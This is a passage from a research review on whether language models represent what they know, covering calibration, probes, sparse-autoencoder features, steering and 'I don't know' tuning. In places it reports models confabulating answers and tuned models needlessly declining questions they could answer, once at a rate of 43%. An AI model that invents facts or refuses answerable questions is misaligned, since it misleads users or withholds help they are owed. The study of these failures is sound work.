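P(IK) responded more sensibly to information in the prompt. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although training had included only questions without accompanying text. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), but misleading hints raised it less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore depended on more than how obscure the question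 looked or how much text came before it.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A model trained to predict its own success may instead learn how hard a question is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design. Model A had trained on four passes over a high-quality dataset, while Model B had trained on one pass over the same data mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict its own results on TriviaQA, then looked at the test questions that only one model got right.

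| Test questions | Number | Model A's mean P(IK) | Model B's mean P(IK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B is right | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone got right, by 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, A and B should have found the same questions hard, so this is evidence of some self-knowledge, but very little. Model B's average confidence was below one half even on the questions that only it got right.

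The researchers also trained classifiers built from each model to predict the other model's successes. When predicting B's successes, a classifier built from B had an AUROC of 0.872, and one built from A had 0.846. B therefore had a small advantage in predicting itself, but A, which had different training data, still got about 93% of the way from chance to B's score. When predicting A's successes, classifiers built from either model scored 0.863, so A had no such advantage. Moon similarly found that OLMo learned a "difficulty prior", but tested an assistant rather than a base model.

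The comparison may understate self-knowledge, though, because A and B shared a design and some of their training data, and they mostly got the same questions right. When two models know the same things, a model that perfectly judged its own knowledge would make the same predictions as one that perfectly judged how difficult questions are in general. A stronger test would use models whose knowledge differs a lot, such as one trained without any text about a particular country.

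### Why predicting tokens could calibrate whole answers

The Anthropic study doesn't explain why a base model would be calibrated about complete answers when its training loss applies to single tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measure confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same thing. If 35 of the 50 answers give Paris as the capital of France, however they word it, then "Paris" is the model's answer and its confidence is 0.7.

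Suppose that a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. One could then lower its loss with a simple rule that applies to all of those questions. The rule multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.86 and the probability of every other answer by 1.33. This brings the largest group's total from 0.7 down to 0.6 and leaves the relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" alone. The part of the loss that depends on the group's total then changes as follows:

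before: −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

after: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule that adjusts the largest group according to the model's confidence can lower its loss. So if pretraining finds all the easy ways to lower the loss, and these rules are easy to learn, a base model should be calibrated.

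The rules are not obviously easy to learn, because a model writes one token at a time. To make a Paris answer less likely overall, it has to adjust the probability of its first word, which may be "Paris", "It's" or "The". That requires an estimate of how likely the finished answer is to be Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make this adjustment if the model had such an estimate at each point in its answer. They assume without proof that pretraining finds every easy improvement, which they consider plausible and which earlier theorems partly support.

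This partly answers the objection to premise 2 that an internal record of how spread out the probabilities are can't lower the loss, since the model may need such a record to get the probabilities right. The theory still doesn't show that every calibrated model has one. It implies that a model that can predict its own answers is calibrated, but the converse may not hold. The record would also describe what the model is likely to say, so it would carry information about truth only because pretraining had matched the model's answers to those in the text.

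The theory makes testable predictions about when a model will be calibrated. The questions must resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The model must also have been trained with the usual prediction loss, which pretraining and instruction tuning use but RLHF and direct preference optimization don't. Finally, the model must be able to predict its answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do if it has to reason through a hard problem first.

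The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. In the Anthropic study, by contrast, bigger models were better calibrated, but that study measured the probabilities of lettered options.

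Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The base version and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. One family of models is weak evidence, but it fits the theory and suggests that preference training harms calibration, rather than post-training in general. The harm may also be superficial, since Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration by adjusting its temperature.

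Asking base models to reason step by step made them underconfident on mathematics. If 20 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 30 give different wrong answers, the most common answer is right but the model's confidence in it is only 0.4. So disagreement among a model's answers is a poor sign that it doesn't know the answer when many wrong answers are possible. Kadavath and colleagues had noticed a related problem with programming tasks, where larger models gave varied answers that were all correct.

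Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether base models can predict their own answers. They trained a small set of extra weights to predict, straight from a GSM8K problem, the distribution of answers the base model would eventually give. This worked well in the same settings where the base model was well calibrated, and badly for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. When a model answers in one word, though, predicting its own answer is almost the same task as giving it, so "knowing" its own answers in the sense the theory requires can amount to little more than ordinary next-token prediction.

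### Probes that read only the question

If a base model does have an estimate of its own success, a probe might find it before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question and then checked the answers. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

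w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question gets a high score if the model's activations for it lie far along the direction w. The researchers found w using trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. Five of the six models had been further trained as assistants or reasoners. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, has no label indicating such training, so its results matter most for premise 2.

For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama would answer correctly from the text of the question, without access to Llama's activations. A separate OpenAI model converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, for the classifier to use. The table gives AUROC for both methods after training on trivia.

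| Test questions | Llama's activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.630 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.558 |

On trivia, a classifier that sees only the text of the question predicts whether Llama will answer correctly better than the probe does. A more flexible classifier, also trained only on the text, raised the score to 0.896. A probe's AUROC of 0.8 is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if the probe beats a good classifier that sees only the question.

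Transfer to new subjects is better evidence, and there the activation probe does better in every case except GSM8K, where both methods are close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a genuine signal of the model's competence that is absent from the question's wording. This goes further than the results, because the probe may be detecting how familiar a name is to the model, and familiarity would also transfer from trivia to birth years and cities. Familiarity wouldn't explain the arithmetic result, although the size of the numbers might.

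Some cases from Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the tuned models, fit the familiarity explanation. Among the people whose birth years it got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith had the lowest. A measure of whether the model knew the answer should have scored all four highly, unless the last two answers were lucky guesses.

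A cutoff chosen on trivia also failed to transfer to birth years. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used such a cutoff to turn Llama's trivia direction into a yes-or-no classifier, the classifier was 52% accurate on birth years, compared with 69% for one trained on birth years. The directions they found from their smaller datasets were mostly unrelated to one another, which they took as a sign that some of those directions reflect cues specific to one dataset.

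Two studies from 2026 control for such cues more carefully. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests. On 444 tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length. The researchers had removed the linear effect of length from the activations the probe used. This rules out one shortcut, but the probe could still rely on other obvious signs that a task is hard.

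*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that passes its text through the same layers repeatedly, using activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning to predict whether its answer will be correct. Among attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer, a probe on these activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. But across questions, the activations did no better than a language model fine-tuned to make the prediction from the visible text.

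The same study still found some signal when comparing two attempts at the same question. General difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both attempts. But the signal may be weak evidence of what the model knew at the start, since the activations could reflect a mistake the model had made in its first 48 tokens.

### Recall and truth

Probes may instead detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether it is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They had each model complete 12,293 statements by supplying a named person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama got 3,506 right.

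Cheang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. Language models pass information between tokens through attention, so the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. An error counted as an associated hallucination if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

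A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago has made an associated error, because it has learned a strong link between Obama and the city. A model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, a guess with little connection to her name. The next table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers, again measured by AUROC. The first three rows are probes, which the researchers trained separately for each kind of error.

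| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal does well on unassociated errors (guesses) and much worse on associated errors (false associations). Page views alone reach 0.87 on unassociated errors, so fame accounts for much of what a probe could use to detect them. Among the least popular people, who make up a third of cases if the three popularity groups are equal in size, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, so a probe is hardly needed there. Among the most popular people, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Users often ask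 about famous people, so they may encounter many associated errors, which probes tend to miss.

Cheang and colleagues' definition of associated errors somewhat favours their conclusion. These errors are defined as depending on the name more than a typical correct answer does, so some resemblance to correct answers is built in. The researchers acknowledge this for the attention results. However, they found the same resemblance when they disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, which they hadn't used for sorting. Their questions cover only four facts about people. The best probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so Llama's activations carried a little information about truth beyond recall and fame.

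These results are compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran's group found, because a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Llama's correct answers and associated errors total 4,912, and 71% of them are correct, so Llama would be perfectly calibrated on them if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.71.

Cheang and colleagues then tried to teach the models to decline. They tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The tuned model declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline when it had a false association than when it had the right answer. When trained on associated errors instead, the model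 declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

How much this weakens the elicitation account depends on what we require of a sense of knowing. Someone who wrongly believes that Obama was born in Chicago will also say that they know where he was born, and we don't conclude that they have no idea what they know. A model's representation that it has something stored about a subject could still be worth connecting to what it says, because it would stop an assistant from inventing a birthplace for Brenda Johnston. But it isn't a representation of knowing in the behavioural sense, which requires the answer to be correct, so an assistant that relied on it would still assert its false beliefs with confidence.

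### What a trained probe contributes

A probe learns from graded answers, which the base model never saw in pretraining. The grades let the probe pick out the features of the activations that go with success. If the fame of a question's subject, its topic and the size of its numbers are all readable from the activations, the probe can combine them into a good predictor even if nothing in the model had combined them before. P(IK) is an extreme case because Kadavath and colleagues updated all the model's weights. Their results show that a base model can easily learn to predict its own success, but not that it could already do so.

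The simplest probes leave less room for this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found their direction just by subtracting one average from another, and as few as 160 labelled questions gave robust results. A probe with so little training can't be computing anything complicated, so the information must have been easy to read from the model's activations. It could still be information about fame. Researchers can make the direction more precise by adding labelled questions, but they can't learn what it represents that way.

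A probe may also pick up information the model needs to write its answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines activations just before the first word of an answer and notes that they are one linear step from the scores of the possible first words, which determine how concentrated the model's probabilities are. A probe there can therefore recover some of the model's confidence even if the model has no separate representation of it. Finding a readable direction there does not show whether the model uses it.

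P(True) needs only a prompt, so it avoids the problem of added training, and it is the best evidence that a base model's behaviour can already draw on information about correctness. The cross-model comparison is the best evidence that some of this information is about the model itself, but the effect was about six percentage points in two models from 2022. Premise 2 is therefore well supported if it means that a base model contains information that predicts whether it will answer correctly. The evidence that the model has a concept of knowing is much weaker, because most of the signal could come from recall, fame and difficulty.

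## Whether the tuned model uses a representation formed in pretraining

A base model contains information that predicts whether it will answer correctly. For the elicitation account to be right, the tuned model must also use that information when it declines to answer. Researchers can test this by finding a representation in the base model, changing it in the tuned model, and checking whether the tuned model declines more or less often. The best-known experiment of this kind supports the elicitation account, but it changed the representation far more than the model ever does by itself. Later work with ordinary-sized changes found much smaller effects for the same features.

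### Finding features for known and unknown names

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents each token at each layer as a list of 2,304 numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything a person would recognise, because the model stores information in directions that involve many of the numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. It rewrites the activations x as

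x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction from the dictionary, each a is the strength with which that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for using many directions, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers call an entry in the dictionary a feature.

Unlike a probe, an SAE learns from ordinary text without graded answers, so a feature that separates what the model knows from what it doesn't is less likely to be something the researchers built. However, they still use graded answers to choose one feature out of thousands.

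Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the base model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

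They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones. For known-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, kept the lowest of the four, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scored 0.7 on players but 0.2 on songs would count as 0.2 at most. This rule favours features that work across subjects, as a concept of knowing would have to do.

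The chosen features distinguish familiar names from altered versions of them. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and an invented "Turquoise Submarine". Since "turquoise" is an ordinary word, the unknown-entity feature can't just be detecting strange spelling. Unknown-entity features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These results are consistent with the models recognizing names they have seen before, which doesn't mean they can answer questions about what those names refer to.

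### Steering the chat model

Google tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 partly on data that encourages it to decline rather than make things up. Ferrando and colleagues asked this version 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered it with the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. With this steering, the model declined nearly every question for all types of entity.

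Turning up the known-entity feature had a weaker effect, lowering the rate of declining only slightly, but it could still change individual answers. For example, Gemma declined without steering to say when a non-existent player called Wilson Brown was born, but answered August 1, 1994 when the feature was turned up.

The researchers also edited the chat model's weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction. The edited model declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the chat model ordinarily uses the direction than the steering was, because the edit removes the signal instead of adding an extreme amount of it. But the edit applied to every layer and token, so it may also have removed other information that lay along the same direction.

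Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat tuning had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. The features separate known from unknown entities in the base model, so pretraining must have formed them. But the claim that the chat model relies on these features when it declines to answer depends on how we interpret the interventions.

A steered model might decline to answer because it has received a signal that the name is unfamiliar, or because the steering has stopped it from retrieving anything. Gemma 2 2B retrieves facts about an entity by attending to its name, and steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even when the model knew the entity. The drop was significantly larger than with nine out of ten randomly chosen features, but in the bigger Gemma 2 9B, it was larger than with only one in ten.

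Steering with the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B decline to answer more often, but the increase was smaller than in the small Gemma model. In Llama, steering with the known-entity feature didn't reduce how often the model declined.

The most direct test of a link to self-report was to ask Gemma, yes or no, whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering moved its answers slightly in the expected direction. If the features carried the model's own sense of what it knows, we would expect them to affect its answers to this question most.

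A separate search in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, found a feature that predicted which of the model's answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about things that people don't know or haven't disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It looks like a concept of what people know, which pretraining text would teach, and the chat model seems to make some use of it when its own answer is doubtful. The correlation alone doesn't show that the feature influences whether the model answers.

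### Declining as the default

In 2025, researchers traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant from Anthropic, to decline questions about unfamiliar people. They identified the features that contributed to the next word and the earlier features that activated them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, it continues with "Pickleball".

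The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. The human-assistant conversation format activates them whatever the user asks, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

If this is right, the tuned model declines by default unless it recognises the name, so it doesn't have to detect its own ignorance. That makes the elicitation account more plausible, because recognising Michael Jordan helps a base model predict text about him, whereas it is less clear why pretraining would produce a representation of not knowing. The circuit also partly fits the rival account, since the format of the prompt turns declining on.

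Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a sport, apparently at random. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, Claude sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty. But turning up the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They studied only the tuned model, with and without the conversation format, so they could only infer that pretraining formed the recognition features from what those features do.

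### Looking for features that tuning adds

If post-training mainly connects existing representations to what the model says, a chat model should share most of its features with its base model. Researchers compare the two with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models but gives each feature a separate vector in each model. A feature whose vector has almost no length in the base model appears to be new in the chat model.

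The results depend heavily on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares two methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The usual method, an L1 penalty on the features' strengths, gave 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of them failed a check for whether they were new, because the base model's activations contained much of the same information and the crosscoder had represented it with other features. The other method, BatchTopK, allows only a fixed average number of active features per token. Most of the features it marked as new passed the same check.

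So a naive comparison exaggerates how many features tuning creates, but tuning does create some. These would count against elicitation only if the distinction between known and unknown were itself new, and Ferrando's group found that distinction in the base model. A new feature for declining could take its input from an old feature for recognising names, as the "can't answer" group of features in Claude seems to.

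### Detecting an invented name without declining

A model can also distinguish invented things from real ones but fail to act on the difference. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Yet Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

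The researchers then tried to use the signal to make Gemma decline. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times didn't change how often the model declined. They also took the difference between the average activations for invented and real names. This direction separated the two sets perfectly, but adding it made Gemma fabricate more.

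The perfect detection is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the difference lies in the names themselves. The length of the vector that represents a name classifies 83% of the cases correctly before Gemma does any processing. The detection tests also used obviously invented names, so they don't show whether Gemma would detect a plausible fake. Gemma declined only 13% of questions with plausible fakes, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", and it may not have detected anything wrong with them.

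Galeone and colleagues summarised the gap between detecting and declining as the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They built both directions from the model's output matrix, which holds a direction for each token that makes that token more likely. The detection direction runs from confident first words such as "The" and "Paris" to cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". The refusal direction runs from words such as "Yes" to words such as "cannot". The cosine was only 0.12, but this partly reflects the researchers' choice of words. For example, "It" is listed as a cautious word for detection but as a compliant word for refusal.

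The researchers found that the cosine doesn't predict behaviour either. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar value of 0.20 and declined every question about an invented thing, so its declining must depend on some signal other than the measured one.

They report almost the same cosine for the base and chat versions of Gemma, 0.1197 and 0.1200, and infer that the geometry formed in pretraining. But they compute the cosine entirely from the output matrix, so the similarity only shows that tuning hardly changed the matrix's rows for those few words.

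Another of their comparisons is more informative. In the base model, real names lay 23.2 units further than invented ones in the direction of cautious first words, while in the chat model invented names lay 49.8 units further in that direction than real ones. The base model already treated the two groups differently, and post-training reversed the difference. We would expect this if the model learned a distinction between names in pretraining and post-training linked it to the words used for declining, but also if post-training taught the model to respond cautiously to odd-looking names.

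Steering worked better with some of the refusal direction mixed in than with the detecting feature. On the plausible fakes, the mixture raised the rate of declining from 13% to 60%, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The mixture was mostly the original word-based detection direction, turned 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. The turn may not matter much, because every angle from 0 to 90 degrees worked about equally well in an earlier trial on 20 invented and 20 real names.

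### Testing features at the values they normally take

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two features from Ferrando's group and confirmed the basic findings. On 800 entities not used to select the features, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

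The original study counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases. Che and Li instead had a language model read each reply and count it as an abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. On the same replies, phrase matching gives an abstention rate of 92.3% under steering, so part of the nearly complete effect in the original study probably came from how it counted abstentions.

Che and Li then compared the steering with the unknown-entity feature's normal strength. On unedited questions, that strength had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7, while the published steering raises it to about 118. They set the feature to a fixed value at the last token of the name and asked another 400 questions about unknown entities.

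| Strength of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The increase of 1.5 percentage points at the natural value is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value added 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering, which also steers the model at the tokens after the name. Most of the steering effect therefore seems to come from those later tokens, where the feature wasn't chosen to recognise anything.

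The 1.5-point result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the feature was already at its usual strength for unknown entities and the edit raised it only somewhat. Moving values between known and unknown entities is a better test. Che and Li paired each question about a known entity with a question of the same form about an unknown one, and measured how much more often the model abstains on the unknown ones (the natural contrast). They then ran three tests.

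- **Installation** copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question. The result is the fraction of the natural contrast by which abstention rises. A value of 1 means the feature's value is enough to produce the whole difference.
- **Removal** copies the value from the known-entity question into the unknown-entity question. The result is the fraction of the contrast by which abstention falls. A value of 1 means the whole difference depends on the feature.
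- **Downstream rescue** starts with an edit at an earlier layer that makes the model abstain less on unknown entities. With that edit still in place, the researchers restore the feature's natural value at a later layer. The result is the fraction of the lost abstention that returns, which shows how much of the earlier edit's effect passed through the feature.

Che and Li applied installation and removal to both published features. They also ran all three tests on a simpler representation, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. They call this a dense direction because it can involve all the numbers in the activations.

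| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The published features account for little of the difference in abstention, but the estimates are imprecise because there are only 148 pairs. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could account for as much as a third of the difference or none of it.

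The last row shows that the tests can give high values. It gives results for a set of features that a very small model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the nurses are". The comparison favours this row, because 147 features at six places in the network are much more likely to account for a whole behaviour than one feature at one place.

The known-entity feature did badly in another test. Models answer questions about a video game better when the question uses its common name, *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it uses a rare name, BFP4F. Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations from the common name's last token into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity feature changed it by −0.2 points. The activations at that token therefore contain the information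 that helps Gemma answer, but the feature accounts for none of the improvement. This test measured accuracy rather than abstention, so it is more relevant to recall than to the choice to decline.

### Dense directions and what can hide use

Llama's dense direction is the best evidence that a representation of familiarity can control abstention without activations being set to extreme values. Llama abstained on 30.0% of questions about known entities and 74.8% of those about unknown ones. When Che and Li copied the direction's value from a question about an unknown entity into one token of a question about a known entity, abstention rose to 70.0%.

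Removing the same information reduced abstention on unknown entities only from 74.8% to 71.8%. Llama may have several signals that a name is unfamiliar, any of which is enough to make it decline. Adding one signal would then produce abstention, even though removing it leaves the others in place. Later layers may also compensate for the edit, as other researchers have found when they disabled parts of a network. In either case, Llama could be using the information even though removing it has little effect.

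But redundancy doesn't explain everything. If the direction alone is enough to make Llama decline, restoring it after the earlier edit should have made Llama decline again in most of the 50 cases where it had stopped. It did so in only 13, so the earlier edit must have had effects that the direction couldn't override.

Gemma's dense direction shows the opposite pattern. Removing it eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, while installing it produced only 0.27. This could happen if Gemma declines only when several conditions are met, so that removing one prevents declining but supplying one isn't enough. So two models of similar type seem to use comparable information differently, and a result for one is a poor guide to the other.

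The dense directions also suggest that the single features may have done so badly because the model spreads its sense of familiarity over many features, each of which matters little. SAEs make this more likely because the features they learn depend partly on chance. Che and Li cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. They also cite Vicentino's replication on a Qwen model, in which removing several features together increased hallucination. Those features may work as a group, although removing many features can also damage a model in ways unrelated to what it knows.

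Even together, these results and the ones from the base model don't show that tuning elicits a representation formed in pretraining. The features that Ferrando's group found date from pretraining, but at natural values they have little demonstrated effect on abstention. The dense directions have clear effects, but Che and Li tested them in tuned models and didn't show that they existed before tuning. A researcher could test this by fitting a direction in the base model and setting it to its natural values in the chat model tuned from that base model.

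### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

Even if someone closed that gap, the representation might track whether the model recognizes a name rather than whether it knows the answer. Ferrando's dataset counted a film as known if the model got two facts about it right, such as its director and genre, so the film would count as known even for a question about its screenwriter. In a sentence such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the model reads the title before it reads which fact to supply, so a feature at the title can't depend on whether the model knows that particular fact.

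Claude 3.5 Haiku makes the kind of mistake this would cause. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one he didn't write. Some of its known-entity features were weakly active and were inhibiting the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed those known-entity features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. Recognizing Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default refusal, although Claude had no correct title to give.

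Cheang's group found the same weakness in a model they had tuned to decline. To find a representation of knowing in the stricter sense, researchers would have to compare questions the model can answer about an entity with questions it can't answer about the same entity.

The steered models' replies are also a poor guide to what they know. Che and Li sorted the replies of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by the reason it gave for not answering. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the number of replies that expressed uncertainty from 52 to 116 out of 400, and the number that claimed some inability from 29 to 79. It also raised the number that rejected the entity or the premise of the question from 43 to 105, although the entities came from Wikidata and very few of them can have been fictitious. In the original study, Gemma declined to give a player's date of birth because it lacked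 access to "real-time information", although a date of birth doesn't depend on such information. A signal of unfamiliarity from pretraining may well help to trigger these replies, but the reasons in them look like phrases the model learned in tuning.

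## Whether supervised tuning on "I don't know" answers elicits or teaches

Researchers can also test the elicitation account by tuning a model on "I don't know" answers and recording which new questions it declines. If the tuning only gets the model to express an existing sense of what it knows, a few examples should be enough, and the model should also decline questions it can't answer in subjects the examples didn't cover. Labeling questions as "known" or "unknown" based on the model's own answers should also work better than using another model's answers.

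Fast learning and transfer would be weak evidence of elicitation on their own, because a model could show both by learning to answer "I don't know" whenever a question looks obscure. It would be harder to explain this way if the model learned better from its own labels than from another model's, because a question looks equally obscure whichever model made the labels.

### Turning failures into training examples

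Cheng and colleagues built their training data from the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA and the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open assistant from Meta. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and label it known if the share that are correct reaches the threshold τ.
2. Write the reply the model should learn. For a known question, this is one of the model's own correct answers. For an unknown question, it is a fixed statement that the answer is beyond the model's knowledge.
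3. Tune the model to reproduce these replies, as in ordinary instruction tuning.

Because the answers in step 2 come from the model itself, the training avoids the risk of imitating human demonstrators, which is that the model is trained to state facts it doesn't know.

The labels depend heavily on the threshold τ. If the model gets a bridge's opening year right six times in ten, Cheng and colleagues, who set τ at 1.0, would teach it to decline, while Yang and colleagues' simplest method, which sets τ at 0.1, would teach it to answer. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 trivia questions and also tried methods that preserve more of the sampling results. One keeps the threshold of 0.1 but begins the less reliable answers with a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this". Another puts all ten attempts into the training data and replaces the wrong ones with an apology,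 so the bridge question appears six times with the right year and four times with the apology.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked base models each question once. They then trained each model on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong. Because this training includes facts the model lacks, it may learn to guess and to flag the guess at the same time.

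### Transfer and needless abstention

Cheng and colleagues first tried a prompt that told the untuned model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. On 11,313 new trivia questions, it declined 54% of those it didn't know. Supervised tuning raised this to 84%, but the tuned model also declined 43% of the questions that the untuned model had answered correctly all ten times. Correct answers fell from 37% of all questions with the prompt to 29% after supervised tuning, although a version trained with direct preference optimization reached 39%.

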